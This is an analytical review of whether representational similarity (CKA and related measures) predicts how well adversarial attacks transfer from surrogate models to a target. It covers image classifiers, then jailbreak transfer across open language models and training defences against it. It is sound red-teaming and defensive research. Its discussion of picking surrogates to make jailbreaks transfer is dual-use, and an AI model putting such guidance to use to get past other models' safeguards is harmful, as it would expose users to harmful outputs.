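The idea of overlapping subspaces comes from Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, who counted how many perpendicular directions fool a network on the same input. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss, and let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be perpendicular directions of length 1. Suppose a step along $r_i$ fools the network if it achieves at least a share $\alpha$ of the gain from a step of the same length along $g$, so that $g\cdot r_i \ge \alpha\lVert g\rVert$. The squares of these $k$ components cannot add up to more than $\lVert g\rVert^2$, so $k\alpha^2 \le 1$ and

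$$k \le \frac{1}{\alpha^2}$$

If a fifth of the full gain is enough to fool the network, there are at most 25 such directions. Tramèr and colleagues prove that an attacker can reach this limit, rounded down to a whole number, if the input has at least that many dimensions.

They then tested the directions on networks that classify handwritten digits. Each perturbation had a length of at most 5, which is equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives averages per picture.

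| Type of network | Directions that fooled the surrogate | Directions that also fooled the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 |

The figure of about 25 shared dimensions that Cox and Bunzel cite comes from the fully connected pair. Their thresholds are for convolutional networks, and the convolutional pair shared only about two dimensions. Perturbations still often transferred between the convolutional networks. Random perturbations from the space spanned by the surrogate's directions fooled the target 63% of the time, compared with 89% for the fully connected pair.

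Tramèr and colleagues measured overlap by trying the perturbations on the target, so overlap in their experiment describes transfer in several directions at once and is not independent evidence of what causes transfer. They did not compare the networks' representations, so their results don't show whether CKA could predict the overlap. They also constructed a version of the digit data on which adversarial examples failed to transfer between a linear and a quadratic classifier, which shows that learning the same task does not guarantee overlap.

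One small experiment casts doubt on choosing surrogates by comparing representations. In *Graph-Based Similarity of Neural Network Representations* (2021), adversarial images made to fool a VGG network, an older convolutional classifier, also fooled three other networks. The networks' representations were fairly similar at all depths on ordinary images but differed on the adversarial ones. The paper concludes that the attacks transferred without activating the same features in each network. The experiment covered only a few networks and used the paper's own similarity measure, so it is at most a reason for caution about CKA.

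### How the study measured similarity

Cox and Bunzel write that previous work "demonstrated effectiveness of CKA similarity scores" for estimating the success of black-box attacks. They cite Klause and Bunzel (2025), *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, whose findings are much more mixed.

Klause and Bunzel compared 20 convolutional networks from torchvision, a public collection of pretrained image models. They ranged from small, simple networks such as AlexNet and SqueezeNet1_1 to large ones such as DenseNet201 and RegNet_X_32GF. The CKA scores of the 190 pairs ranged from 0.32 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The most similar pair was SqueezeNet1_1 and MNASNet0_5, both designed to run on small devices. The least similar pair was VGG11_BN and DenseNet201.

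Klause and Bunzel do not explain how they combined the layer scores into one score per pair of networks. The mean over individual layer pairs was also 0.45, so they probably averaged the whole heatmap. If so, a network would not score 1 against an exact copy of itself, because its early layers differ from its late ones. For example, if each layer of a three-layer network scored 1 with its own copy, 0.4 with its neighbours and 0.2 with the layer two steps away, the average over the nine cells would be 0.56, which barely passes the suggested threshold for a similar surrogate.

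Klause and Bunzel noticed that layers at the same relative depth were the most alike, and designed the Diagonal Box Similarity (DBS) score to focus on them. They draw a line from one corner of the heatmap to the other, place a box around each cell on the line, and average the absolute CKA scores of all the cells inside the boxes:

$$\mathrm{DBS} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{(i,j)\in U}|S_{ij}|$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the CKA between layer $i$ of one network and layer $j$ of the other, and $U$ is the set of cells in at least one box. Each box extends $r$ cells from its centre in every direction. Cox and Bunzel tried 19 box sizes and chose a size of 5 after looking at the heatmaps, because it separated the networks well and gave high scores within families such as VGG and ResNet. With this size, DBS ranged from 0.40 to 0.75, and they suggest thresholds of 0.7 and 0.45.

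A box of fixed size covers a larger share of a small heatmap. With $r = 5$, the boxes cover about 78% of the cells for two networks of 20 layers, but 10% for two networks of 200 layers. DBS is therefore close to an ordinary average for shallow networks and much more selective for deep ones. Klause and Bunzel found no significant difference between DBS and CKA in predicting transfer.

Klause and Bunzel omit several details needed to reproduce the scores, including the dataset, the number of probe inputs, the kernel and the estimator. The absolute value in the DBS formula suggests that they used the debiased estimator, since the usual one never gives a negative score. If they used the usual estimator with few probe inputs, layer width would have inflated the scores.

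It is also unclear which layers were the most similar. Klause and Bunzel report the highest similarity between "DataParallel layers", which they describe as the first layer of every network. But PyTorch's documentation describes *DataParallel* as a container that holds a whole network and splits the inputs among several processors. Some CKA software, such as the public package greatx, records the output of every component by default. For a container, that output would be the network's final class scores. If Klause and Bunzel's software did the same, some of the similarity they attribute to early layers is similarity between final outputs. The abstract of the conference version, *Exploring the Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), no longer names these layers.

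### No consistent correlation with transfer

The researchers made adversarial examples on each network with 14 attacks and tried them on the other 19 networks. The table shows the average success rates after transfer, with standard deviations in brackets. The fast gradient sign method is the single-step attack from the panda example, and projected gradient descent repeats it in small steps. A dash means the researchers did not run that version.

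| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 46% (19) | 75% (12) |
| Fast gradient sign method | 64% (22) | 83% (7) |
| Auto conjugate gradient | 89% (6) | 89% (5) |
| Carlini–Wagner, $L_0$ version | 92% (3) | 93% (3) |
| Carlini–Wagner, $L_2$ version | 93% (3) | 93% (3) |
| DeepFool | 92% (3) | – |
| Spatial transformation | 94% (3) | – |
| Square attack | – | 94% (3) |
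| Boundary attack | – | 94% (3) |

For every surrogate and attack, the researchers used four correlation measures to test whether the surrogate's similarity to the other networks correlated with the attack's success against them. AlexNet, the VGG networks and the DenseNets showed some correlation, while the ResNets and RegNets showed none. No attack had a consistent correlation across surrogates. Some coefficients exceeded 0.8, but plots of the data showed no clear pattern. Some of the highest values came from attacks that used AlexNet as the surrogate, whose success rates differed by only seven percentage points between targets.

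Even the correlations Klause and Bunzel found are hard to interpret. They used absolute values, so a surrogate whose attacks worked better on dissimilar networks would also count as evidence of a relationship, although the proposal requires attacks to work better on similar ones. With 20 surrogates and 14 attacks, there are 280 correlations for each measure. If similarity and attack success were unrelated, about 14 of the 280 Pearson correlations would still exceed 0.46 in absolute value by chance.

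They also held the surrogate fixed and compared targets. A tester has one target and wants to compare surrogates, so the calculation should hold the target fixed. The difference matters because some targets are easier to fool than others, whatever the surrogate. Transferred attacks succeeded on average 87.26% of the time against RegNet_X_32GF and 68.02% against SqueezeNet1_1.

Individual cases are also evidence against the idea that similar networks are the most useful surrogates. SqueezeNet1_1 was most similar to MNASNet0_5, but that pair had one of the lowest success rates. DenseNets had low similarity to other architectures, but attacks from other networks succeeded against them 83% to 85% of the time. AlexNet was the best surrogate for eight of the 14 attacks, and Klause and Bunzel attribute this to its simplicity.

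### The decision tree

The more encouraging results come from a decision tree, a model that predicts by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to its inputs. Klause and Bunzel trained it to predict the success rate for each pair of networks from the pair's similarity scores and the number of layers in each network. They used 80% of the data for training and the rest for testing.

They measured the tree's percentage improvement in mean squared error over a baseline that predicts the average training success rate for every pair. An improvement of 100% would mean perfect predictions, and a negative value means the tree did worse than the baseline. They also counted how many predictions came within one percentage point of the true success rate.

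| Attacks | Targeted: improvement | Targeted: within one point | Untargeted: improvement | Untargeted: within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 99% | 96% | 95% | 74% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98% | 91% | 94% | 71% |
| All with low variation | 68% | 35% | 61% | 33% |
| White-box | −15% | 3% | −34% | 4% |
| Projected gradient descent and fast gradient sign | −6% | 4% | −19% | 1% |
| All attacks | −2% | 8% | −25% | 4% |

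In this table, "black-box" and "white-box" describe the attacker's access to the surrogate, not to the target. The untargeted black-box group appears to contain only one attack, spatial transformation, which rotates and shifts the picture. An attacker doesn't need a surrogate's gradients to use it against the target.

The tree's successful predictions are less useful than they look because these attacks worked almost equally well on every pair. If the standard deviation of three percentage points describes the spread over pairs, then predicting 94% every time gives a typical error of about three points. Cutting the squared error by 99% reduces that to about 0.3 points. The tree found a real pattern in the data, but few security decisions depend on whether an attack succeeds 93% or 95% of the time. Where success varied widely, as it did for projected gradient descent, the tree was less accurate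 than predicting the average every time.

The failures are also weak evidence against CKA. The listed inputs don't include the type of attack, so the tree could not distinguish attacks with very different success rates. Suppose that on one pair of models, projected gradient descent succeeds 46% of the time and Carlini–Wagner 93%. A tree trained only on the first result may predict 46% for the second and miss by 47 points. Predicting their average, about 70%, would halve the error. This probably explains much of the poor result for white-box attacks as a group, which includes Carlini–Wagner attacks, since the tree predicted those well on their own.

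### What the tree may have learned

The tree may have used the number of layers to identify individual networks, since most of the 20 networks have different depths. It could then learn that attacks on SqueezeNet1_1 often fail and attacks on RegNet_X_32GF often succeed, without using the similarity scores. Klause and Bunzel report no run without those scores, so there is no way to tell how much CKA contributed.

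The way they split the data would have made this easy. Twenty networks give 380 ordered pairs of surrogate and target, and a fifth of that is 76. The reported 73.68% for untargeted black-box attacks equals 56 out of 76. The 91.45% for targeted Carlini–Wagner attacks equals 139 out of 152, and 152 is the number of results from two attacks on 76 pairs each. The researchers therefore seem to have split the individual results at random rather than the networks. Each network in a test pair would then also appear in about 30 training pairs.

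When a group pools two attacks, the same pair of networks can appear in both the training and the test data. The two Carlini–Wagner attacks, for example, have nearly equal average success rates, and the tree has no information that distinguishes them. If they also perform alike on each pair, the tree can predict one attack's result by repeating the other's from the training data, where a random split would place it about 80% of the time.

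When an organisation tests a new network, though, that network won't be in the training data. A researcher could imitate this by removing every pair that contains a given network, training on the rest and predicting the removed pairs. Comparing predictions with and without CKA would then show whether CKA improves them. For pairs where both networks are known, it would also help to compare the tree with a simple baseline that adds an average effect for each surrogate to an average effect for each target.

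Klause and Bunzel say they could not explain the tree's accuracy. They found no clear pattern when they inspected the tree, and they call for further research before anyone generalises from the results. Cox and Bunzel omit these reservations when they cite the study.

### Success rates that conflict with other research

Any conclusion about predicting success also depends on accurate success rates, and some of them are surprising. Targeted attacks are normally harder than untargeted ones, but in Klause and Bunzel's study, targeted projected gradient descent succeeded 75% of the time after transfer, while the untargeted version succeeded only 46% of the time.

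*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) covers a similar set of 18 ImageNet networks and reports the opposite. Untargeted attacks transferred much better than targeted ones, even though a targeted attack counted as successful if the chosen label was among the target network's five most likely answers. The targeted fast gradient sign method succeeded less than 3% of the time even on the network used to create the attack. Klause and Bunzel report 83% on other networks, which is very hard to reconcile with this unless they counted any wrong answer as a success. They don't say how they defined success. Counting any wrong answer would explain the high targeted rates, but not why the untargeted versions did worse.

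The ranking of the attacks is also unusual. In Klause and Bunzel's results, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool both succeed more than 90% of the time, but *TREND* (2020) found that both transferred worse than projected gradient descent, and it advises against using DeepFool for transfer attacks. It explains that the two methods look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, so their examples end up just across its decision boundary and often fail to cross the target's. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* likewise puts Carlini–Wagner last among four attacks.

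*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark, gives typical success rates for attacks that use ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The untargeted fast gradient sign method fooled VGG-16 54.6% of the time and a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture, 11.9% of the time. An iterative version of the method did worse, at 36.5% and 7.5%. Only attacks designed for transfer exceeded 90% on VGG-16. Targeted attacks transfer less often. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), their average success from ResNet-50 to four transformer-based networks ranged from 3.1% to 16.2%, depending on the method. Transfer between convolutional networks should be easier, but Klause and Bunzel's rates of 75% to 94% are much higher.

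In the study, seven attack methods succeeded at least 89% of the time after transfer, compared with about 87% for attacks tested on the network they were made for. This may be because some of the errors had another cause, such as rescaling the pictures incorrectly for the target. Any such problem did not affect all attacks equally, since projected gradient descent succeeded only 46% of the time. Running ordinary pictures through the same procedure would show how many mistakes occur without an attack.

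The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The text gives a range of 75% to 92% for untargeted projected gradient descent after transfer, which cannot be right if the average is 46%. Such errors make the study a poor basis for choosing thresholds or calculating risk, though they do not show that CKA is unrelated to transfer.

### How many surrogates pass the thresholds

Cox and Bunzel took their thresholds of 0.55 and 0.35 from the range of CKA scores in the study, without evidence that attack success changes at either value. The scores had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so each threshold is exactly two standard deviations from the mean.

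If the scores were normally distributed and independent, about 2.3% of pairs, or roughly four of the 190, would lie beyond each threshold. For a typical target, there would be a 35% chance that at least one of the other 19 networks was similar enough to be a surrogate, and the same chance that at least one was dissimilar enough. Only about one target in eight would have both. The real scores are not independent, since the DenseNets have low scores with most other architectures, but the calculation shows that a tester may need a much larger pool than 20 networks.

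How strict these thresholds are depends on how the tester computes CKA. For individual layer pairs, Klause and Bunzel found a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.20, so 0.55 is only half a standard deviation above the mean. If these scores were also normally distributed, about 31% of layer pairs would score above 0.55. A tester who compares only the last layer before the output therefore cannot use thresholds based on averages over whole networks.

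A more portable rule would use ranks, such as choosing the most similar and least similar tenths of the candidates. It would always supply surrogates from both ends, but the tester would still need evidence that the ranking is related to transfer.

### Whether the chosen set improves coverage

Even if CKA measured subspace overlap perfectly, similarity to the target would not be enough to achieve good coverage. Let $A_t$ be the set of perturbations that fool the target and $A_s$ the set that fool surrogate $s$. A group of surrogates $G$ can reveal at most the share

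$$C(G) = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{s\in G}(A_s\cap A_t)\right|}{|A_t|}$$

of the target's weaknesses. Suppose the target has 100 weaknesses and surrogate a shares 60 of them. The next table shows what different second surrogates would add.

| Second surrogate | Weaknesses shared with the target | Of these, not found with a | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the target | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Moderately similar | 30 | 25 | 85 |
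| Dissimilar | 5 | 5 | 65 |

The dissimilar surrogate adds the least, although everything it finds is new. In Cox and Bunzel's own diagram, the dissimilar models barely overlap with the target. Attacks from such models may fail, and the tester would learn little about the target's weaknesses from these failures. Including them in an average would make the target look safer than it is against an attacker who chooses surrogates well.

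Coverage depends on surrogates that overlap with the target in different places. Cox and Bunzel recognise this when they say that the surrogates' subspaces should not overlap one another. But their formal rule uses only each surrogate's similarity to the target, so it does not ensure that the surrogates differ.

Because CKA is a cosine, a calculation for a single layer makes this precise. Let $P$ and $Q$ be two centred Gram matrices with norm 1 and a CKA of 0 with each other. Suppose that the target has the Gram matrix $P$ and the two surrogates have

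$$K_1 = 0.55P + 0.835Q, \qquad K_2 = 0.35P + 0.937Q$$

Two surrogates can have CKA scores of 0.55 and 0.35 with the target but a CKA of $0.55\times0.35 + 0.835\times0.937 \approx 0.97$ with each other. The tester would count one as similar to the target and the other as dissimilar, even though their representations are nearly identical. Conversely, two surrogates that both score 0.55 with the target can have a CKA of 0 with each other.

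Cox (2026), in *AI Red Teaming Has A Subspace Solution*, describes a version that partly fixes this. The tester trains a set of models, compares them with one another, selects models that span as wide a range of similarities as possible, and tries attacks from each selected model on all the others. Cox adds that CKA is only one possible measure and that the choice of measure is not the important part. Cox also claims that the method can map the adversarial subspaces of any AI system, but the newsletter contains no experimental results to support this. Testing the attacks across models would still provide useful evidence, because it measures transfer directly.

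Research on attacks that use several surrogates at once gives some support for choosing surrogates that differ from one another. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), sets drawn from different families of networks generally produced more transferable attacks than sets from a single family. The gains slowed once the attacker had more than about 20 models. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a method for building such a set of object detectors. The method starts with the two detectors whose gradients are least alike, then adds others according to how similar their gradients are to those of the detectors already chosen. These attackers optimise one perturbation against the whole set, while Cox and Bunzel's tester attacks from each surrogate separately, so the benefit may not fully carry over to their tests.

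### The case for a mixed set

The best reason to include dissimilar surrogates is that CKA might be wrong. If a tester uses only models with high CKA scores, a flaw in the measure could exclude the most dangerous surrogate every time. Zheng and colleagues also favour a varied set of surrogates, because it is less likely to miss a pattern of weakness that the target might have.

The protection has a drawback. For example, suppose a tester has time to try two of 20 candidates, ten similar and ten dissimilar, and one of the 20 is the strongest surrogate.

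| Chance that the strongest surrogate is in the similar group | Two similar surrogates | One from each group | Two at random from all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (CKA is informative) | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% (CKA is uninformative) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% (CKA is misleading) | 4% | 10% | 10% |

Each entry is the probability that the tester tries the strongest surrogate. For the mixed pair, this probability is the same whether or not CKA works, which is the protection claimed in the defence. But picking two surrogates at random gives the same probability without any CKA scores. In this example, CKA helps the tester only if they trust it enough to favour one group.

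A mixed set could also help with the regression. If success rises steadily with similarity, the tester can estimate the slope more precisely from surrogates at the two extremes than from surrogates in the middle. The estimate would still be rough with only a few models. Suppose the tester uses five surrogates from each extreme, and the success rates within each group have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The difference between the group averages then has a standard error of about 7.6 points, so the tester could easily miss a real difference of 15 points. The tester also cannot tell from the two extremes alone whether success peaks somewhere between them.

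That last possibility matters because the rule doesn't require any surrogate with a score between 0.35 and 0.55, where about 95% of the pairs would fall if the scores were normally distributed. A tester who wants protection against a faulty similarity measure should also sample from this middle range.

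## Evidence from language models

Jailbreaks are adversarial texts that get a chatbot to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. An attacker can prepare a jailbreak on a language model with public weights and send it to a different model, so testers have to choose surrogates here too. Two research teams have each measured similarity and transfer across 20 language models. Both teams also trained models further to change their similarity and see whether transfer changed with it.

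### Opposite correlations within and across families

In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) gave the same harmful prompts to 20 open models, most with about seven billion parameters. They recorded the activations halfway through each network, at the last token of the prompt, and computed CKA for every pair of models. They also measured how often attacks developed on one model succeeded against another, with 100 prompts in each direction. Their rank correlations cover three model families, which they call Mistral, Llama and Eastern (Qwen and Yi, both Chinese).

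| Similarity measure | Correlation with transfer, same family | Correlation with transfer, different families |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | +0.91 | −0.34 |
| Variance explained | +0.72 | −0.51 |
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | +0.74 | −0.69 |
| Distance ratio | +0.57 | −0.30 |

Variance explained measures how well a linear map predicts one model's activations from the other's. RSA ranks the distances between all pairs of prompts in each model and correlates the two rankings. The distance ratio shows whether two models separate harmful from harmless prompts equally clearly.

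The full results suggest that these figures arise because Mistral models are easy to attack. This explanation is simpler than the face-value reading, which is that CKA is a good guide among close relatives of the target but slightly misleading between families. That reading would be bad news for most testers, whose candidates come from several families. The following table groups the pairs by family and averages the success rates over both directions. It uses RSA because the paper reports RSA for nearly every pair but CKA for fewer.

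| Kind of pair | Pairs | RSA | Average transfer success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Mistral | 15 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 48% |
| Both Llama, or both Eastern | 11 | 0.74 to 0.93 | 8% |
| One Llama, one Eastern | 10 | 0.72 to 0.84 | 8% |
| One Mistral, one from another family | 42 | 0.08 to 0.14 | 27% |

Within families, the Mistral pairs are the most similar and also have the most vulnerable targets, so the correlation between similarity and transfer is positive. Across families, the pairs that include a Mistral model are the least similar, but half of the attacks in those pairs are on a vulnerable model, so the correlation is negative. Both correlations could arise even if similarity had no effect on transfer.

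This grouping can explain much of the +0.91. Every Mistral pair had a higher success rate than every other same-family pair. If CKA only ranked the 15 Mistral pairs above the other 11, with a random order within each group, the rank correlation would still be about +0.73. Reaching +0.91 also requires some agreement within the groups. With RSA, the correlation is about 0.6 among the Mistral pairs and 0.3 among the ten Llama pairs. The Mistral correlation depends heavily on the model Solar, which is less similar to the others and harder to attack. Without Solar's five pairs, that correlation falls to about 0.1.

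### Which models and pairs count

The correlations use only 13 of the 20 models, giving 26 pairs within families and 52 across them. Wertheizer and colleagues define a family as models that share an architecture or training history and have uniformly similar representations. Similarity was therefore one of the criteria for choosing the pairs used to study it. They left out Gemma and DeepSeek because neither resembled its supposed relatives, and they put Baichuan2 in the Llama family because its representations resemble those of Llama models, though it is not derived from one. As a result, CKA within families ranges only from 0.92 to 1.00. Every pair in the Mistral family rounds to 1.00, so their ranking depends on differences in the third decimal place or beyond.

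They also dropped Hermes-2, a Mistral model, because attacks made on it worked well against its relatives, but attacks made on its relatives seldom worked against it. The researchers regard this asymmetry as noise because it has nothing to do with similarity. But it matters to a tester, since transfer was weak despite high CKA. With Hermes-2 included, the same-family correlation for CKA is +0.78 over 32 pairs.

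The reported p-values come from a permutation test, which compares the real correlation with those from shuffled data. The researchers do not mention adjusting for pairs that share a model. Each of the six Mistral models appears in five same-family pairs, so one unusually vulnerable model raises five success rates. The 26 pairs therefore carry much less information than 26 independent observations would. A better test would shuffle the model names within each family, which preserves this dependence and the differences between families. No independent replication of the correlations seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

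### The same results for a fixed target

These correlations mix many targets and both directions of attack. The next table uses the full transfer results to compare surrogates, including Hermes-2, for each of the six Mistral targets separately.

| Target | Average success, surrogates from the same family | Average success, other surrogates | Best surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32% | 27% | Starling, 38% |
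| Zephyr | 57% | 56% | Llama-2 and Qwen, 67% |
| Starling | 54% | 44% | OpenChat, 78% |
| OpenChat | 49% | 42% | Starling, 73% |
| NeuralChat | 73% | 74% | DeepSeek and Vicuna, 82% |
| Solar | 21% | 16% | Mistral-7B, 28% |

Surrogates from the target's own family do only about five percentage points better on average, and the advantage isn't universal. For Vicuna, a Llama model, surrogates from its own family succeeded 10% of the time and the others 15%.

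Starling and OpenChat are the clearest evidence that similarity helps in choosing a surrogate. Their RSA rounds to 1.00, and attacks developed on either model work about as well against the other as attacks developed on that other model directly. Zephyr is evidence against this, because its two best surrogates come from other families, whose RSA with Zephyr is only about 0.1. Their attacks succeed 67% of the time, compared with 58% for the best surrogate from Zephyr's own family, but each rate is based on 100 prompts, so the difference could be chance.

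Some of these successes may not be transfer. NeuralChat gave unsafe answers to between 60% and 82% of the prompts, whichever model the attack came from. The transfer table has no figures for the same prompts without an attack, so it doesn't show how many NeuralChat would have answered anyway.

### Very similar models and strong transfer

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) used a measure of transfer that largely avoids the problem of vulnerable targets. They ran 10,329 known attacks on 20 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters, and sampled ten responses to each attack from each model. They tested whether the strongest attacks on one model were also the ones that succeeded on another.

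The score is the probability that an attack which succeeded on the target was stronger on the surrogate than an attack which failed on the target. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The score depends on which attacks succeed, not how many, so a target doesn't get a high score just because most attacks on it succeed. This makes the score less useful to a tester, who wants to know how many attacks succeed.

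They measured similarity by nearest-neighbour overlap rather than CKA, with 100 neighbours per prompt. They used 10,000 harmless prompts so that the models' refusals would not affect the measurement.

They compared 380 pairs, counting each pair in both directions. The overlap and the averaged transfer score are the same either way, so only 190 pairs are distinct. In this collection, all pairs with high overlap showed strong transfer, but so did some with low overlap. A tester could therefore use high overlap to find some good surrogates, but could not safely discard the other candidates. This is a better argument for including dissimilar surrogates than the one Cox and Bunzel make, although low overlap alone doesn't show which of them will transfer strongly.

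Angell and colleagues report a tighter relation between similarity and transfer among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Only six of their models are that large, which makes 15 distinct pairs, three of them between versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama. They also measured similarity at 80% of each network's depth because similarity there predicted transfer best, so the relation may be weaker in new models.

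Their result may not hold for CKA, because the two measures can behave differently on the same models, as they did in Gröger and colleagues' analysis.

### Training a model away from an anchor

A correlation might arise because some third factor, such as shared training data, makes models both similar and vulnerable to the same attacks. Changing the similarity directly is a stronger test. Wertheizer and colleagues did this as a defence. They added a small set of trainable weights to a model and trained them to lower its CKA, on harmful prompts, with a second model that stays fixed, called the anchor. The full loss has five terms:

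$$\mathcal L = \gamma\,\mathrm{CKA}(X_d, X_a) + \alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{refusal}} + \beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{coherency}} + \varepsilon\,\mathcal L_{\text{KL}} + \delta\,\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}$$

Here $X_d$ and $X_a$ are the representations of the defended model and the anchor. The refusal term moves the activations for harmful prompts towards a direction associated with refusing, and the LM term trains the model on sample refusals. The coherency term keeps activations near their original values, most strongly for harmless prompts, and the KL term does the same for the model's outputs on harmless prompts. Training uses 30 harmful prompts and no attacks.

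Transfer success fell to 1.1% or less on all five defended models, but only Mistral-7B had started with a high rate, at 36%. After hand-checking, the starting rates for the other four were below 3%. For Qwen-7B, which is not one of the five, the researchers report that CKA fell by 0.63 on harmful prompts and changed by 0.01 on harmless prompts. For Mistral-7B, they report a fall of 0.48.

The researchers' own test on Mistral, which changed only the weight $\gamma$ of the CKA term, suggests that this term is not the core of the defence, although they describe it that way.

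| Weight of the CKA term | CKA with anchor, harmful prompts | CKA with anchor, harmless prompts | Transfer success | Change in refusals of acceptable requests | Change in answer quality (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0% | +32 points | −0.29 |
| 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0% | +76 points | −1.42 |
| 0.7 (chosen) | 0.28 | 0.97 | 1.1% | +4 points | −0.05 |
| 1.4 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.5% | +49 points | −2.34 |

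Without the CKA term, no attack transferred, even though CKA with the anchor was about twice as high as in the chosen version. The other losses were enough to stop the attacks. At the chosen weight, the visible benefit of the CKA term is that the model refuses far fewer acceptable requests.

A comparison of two versions of Qwen-7B supports the same conclusion. Their CKA with the anchor on harmful prompts was almost the same, 0.13 and 0.12, but attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time against one and 14% to 19% of the time against the other. The versions were meant to differ only in whether the CKA term covered harmful prompts alone or harmless prompts as well.

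The CKA term may also have had little to work with in many training steps. With only two prompts, centring turns the two rows of activations into $v$ and $-v$ for some vector $v$, so the centred Gram matrix is

$$\lVert v\rVert^2\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

for any model. CKA between any two models is then exactly 1, and training cannot lower it. The paper states that a typical step includes one or two harmful prompts, with a minimum of two for the CKA term, although it gives larger numbers elsewhere. For four of the five defended models, the CKA term used only harmful prompts.

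On Mistral, the defense reduced attack success to between 0% and 3% for all 20 source models, including close relatives such as Zephyr (from 45% to 0%) and unrelated models such as Falcon (from 42% to 1%). If shared geometry let attacks transfer, moving a model away from one anchor should protect it most against attacks from models similar to that anchor. Even an undefended copy of the defended model worked as an anchor in some tests. A general increase in resistance to harmful requests would explain these results at least as well as the loss of a geometry shared with particular models.

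### Damage from repulsion and attacks that still worked

Wertheizer and colleagues report that the CKA term alone also brought attack success close to zero, which is the best evidence that the term has an effect. At the strength this required, however, it garbled the model's answers to harmless requests. Their automated judge counts a garbled answer as a failed attack, so a broken model is scored as very safe. They usefully measured garbling separately, but the result can't show whether attacks failed because the models no longer shared a geometry or because the defended model no longer worked properly.

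Despite low transfer, the defended models were still vulnerable to some attacks. When attackers had the defended model's weights, the defence reduced their success rate in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model and increased it in none. But attacks on the embeddings, the numerical form in which text enters the network, still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models. One text-based attack on Llama-3 succeeded 42% of the time, down from 50% before the defence.

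The gains were smaller on a second set of harmful prompts, where average attack success fell from 5.3% to 2.7%. Most of the drop again came from Mistral, while the rate for Qwen-1.5-14B rose from 5.4% to 6.4%. The measurements also depend on the judge. On Llama-3, one automated count rose from 2.5% to 2.9% after the defence. Hand-checking removed answers with no usable harmful content, which lowered the rates to 1.5% before the defence and 0.4% after.

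The equivalent networks described earlier show that lowering CKA does not necessarily protect a model by itself. At most, a lower CKA can be a sign of some other change that does protect it.

### Making two models more alike

Angell and colleagues made models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless questions. They did this with three pairs of models from different families. The nearest-neighbour overlap rose by between 0.10 and 0.14, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42. Attacks that were strong on the imitating model then succeeded more often on the imitated one. The training used none of the imitated model's answers to harmful requests, so the imitating model could not directly copy its weaknesses.

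I find this more persuasive than the defence, because nothing in the training aimed at attack success. It still changes more than similarity.

A model trained to imitate another's answers becomes more like it in both outputs and activations, and either change could make attacks on the first model work better on the second. Training the same model to imitate a third, unrelated model would show how much of the gain comes from fine-tuning in general. The measurement is also flawed because it averages over attacks that are strong on the imitating model, and that set changes during training. If training made the model harder to attack, only the attacks that work on most models would remain in the set, which would by itself raise the average success rate on other models.

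Transfer also did not follow similarity closely during training. Overlap rose sharply at the start and then levelled off, but transfer did not show the same pattern. The researchers suggest this is because they measured similarity at one layer, whereas an attack depends on the whole network.

### High CKA with different vulnerability

Other work on language models shows that CKA can miss large changes in behaviour. *Unlearning* is further training meant to remove a model's harmful knowledge or behaviour. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) tests whether unlearning on text also protects models that accept both text and images, and uses debiased CKA to compare each model before and after. In five of six cases, a larger change in the representations of the kind of input not used for unlearning accompanied stronger protection. In the sixth case, a model called LLaVA, the success rate of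 image attacks fell from 86% to 1%, yet CKA on harmful images was 0.95.

In the paper's explanation, unlearning moved the boundary between answering and refusing but left the representations almost unchanged. To a tester using CKA, the original LLaVA and its unlearned version would look like near-copies, yet one is very vulnerable to these attacks and the other hardly at all. The experiment does not measure transfer between the two versions, but it shows that a tester can infer little from a CKA of 0.95 about how often attacks on the target will succeed.

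Very large activations can also distort CKA. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared Qwen2-0.5B with FLAN-T5, which has a different architecture. In the middle layers, CKA was about 0.01 for the trained models and 0.81 for untrained versions with random weights. Nearest-neighbour overlap was higher for the trained pair, as expected, at 0.18 to 0.30 compared with about 0.05 for the untrained pair. The paper attributes CKA's reversed order to a few very large activations in the trained models. Using only a few dozen words and phrases as inputs may also have inflated the untrained pair's CKA score.

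The same study placed translated activations from one model inside another. This changed the receiving model's output as intended for only one of three pairs, although all three pairs were about equally similar. The study did not involve attacks, but Gupta and colleagues found a similar result for attacks on internal representations. These attacks transferred between language models whose activations pointed in nearly the same directions, such as fine-tuned versions of one model. They mostly failed between independently developed models, although some of those pairs had CKA scores as high as 0.99.

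## Other ways to choose surrogates and how to compare them

A tester who owns the target can compare its gradients or outputs with a candidate surrogate's, or try a few attacks. Cox and Bunzel explain their choice of CKA by comparing it with CCA and SVCCA, which also use only activations. Methods that use information about attacks are more serious alternatives to CKA than either of these.

### Measuring transfer directly

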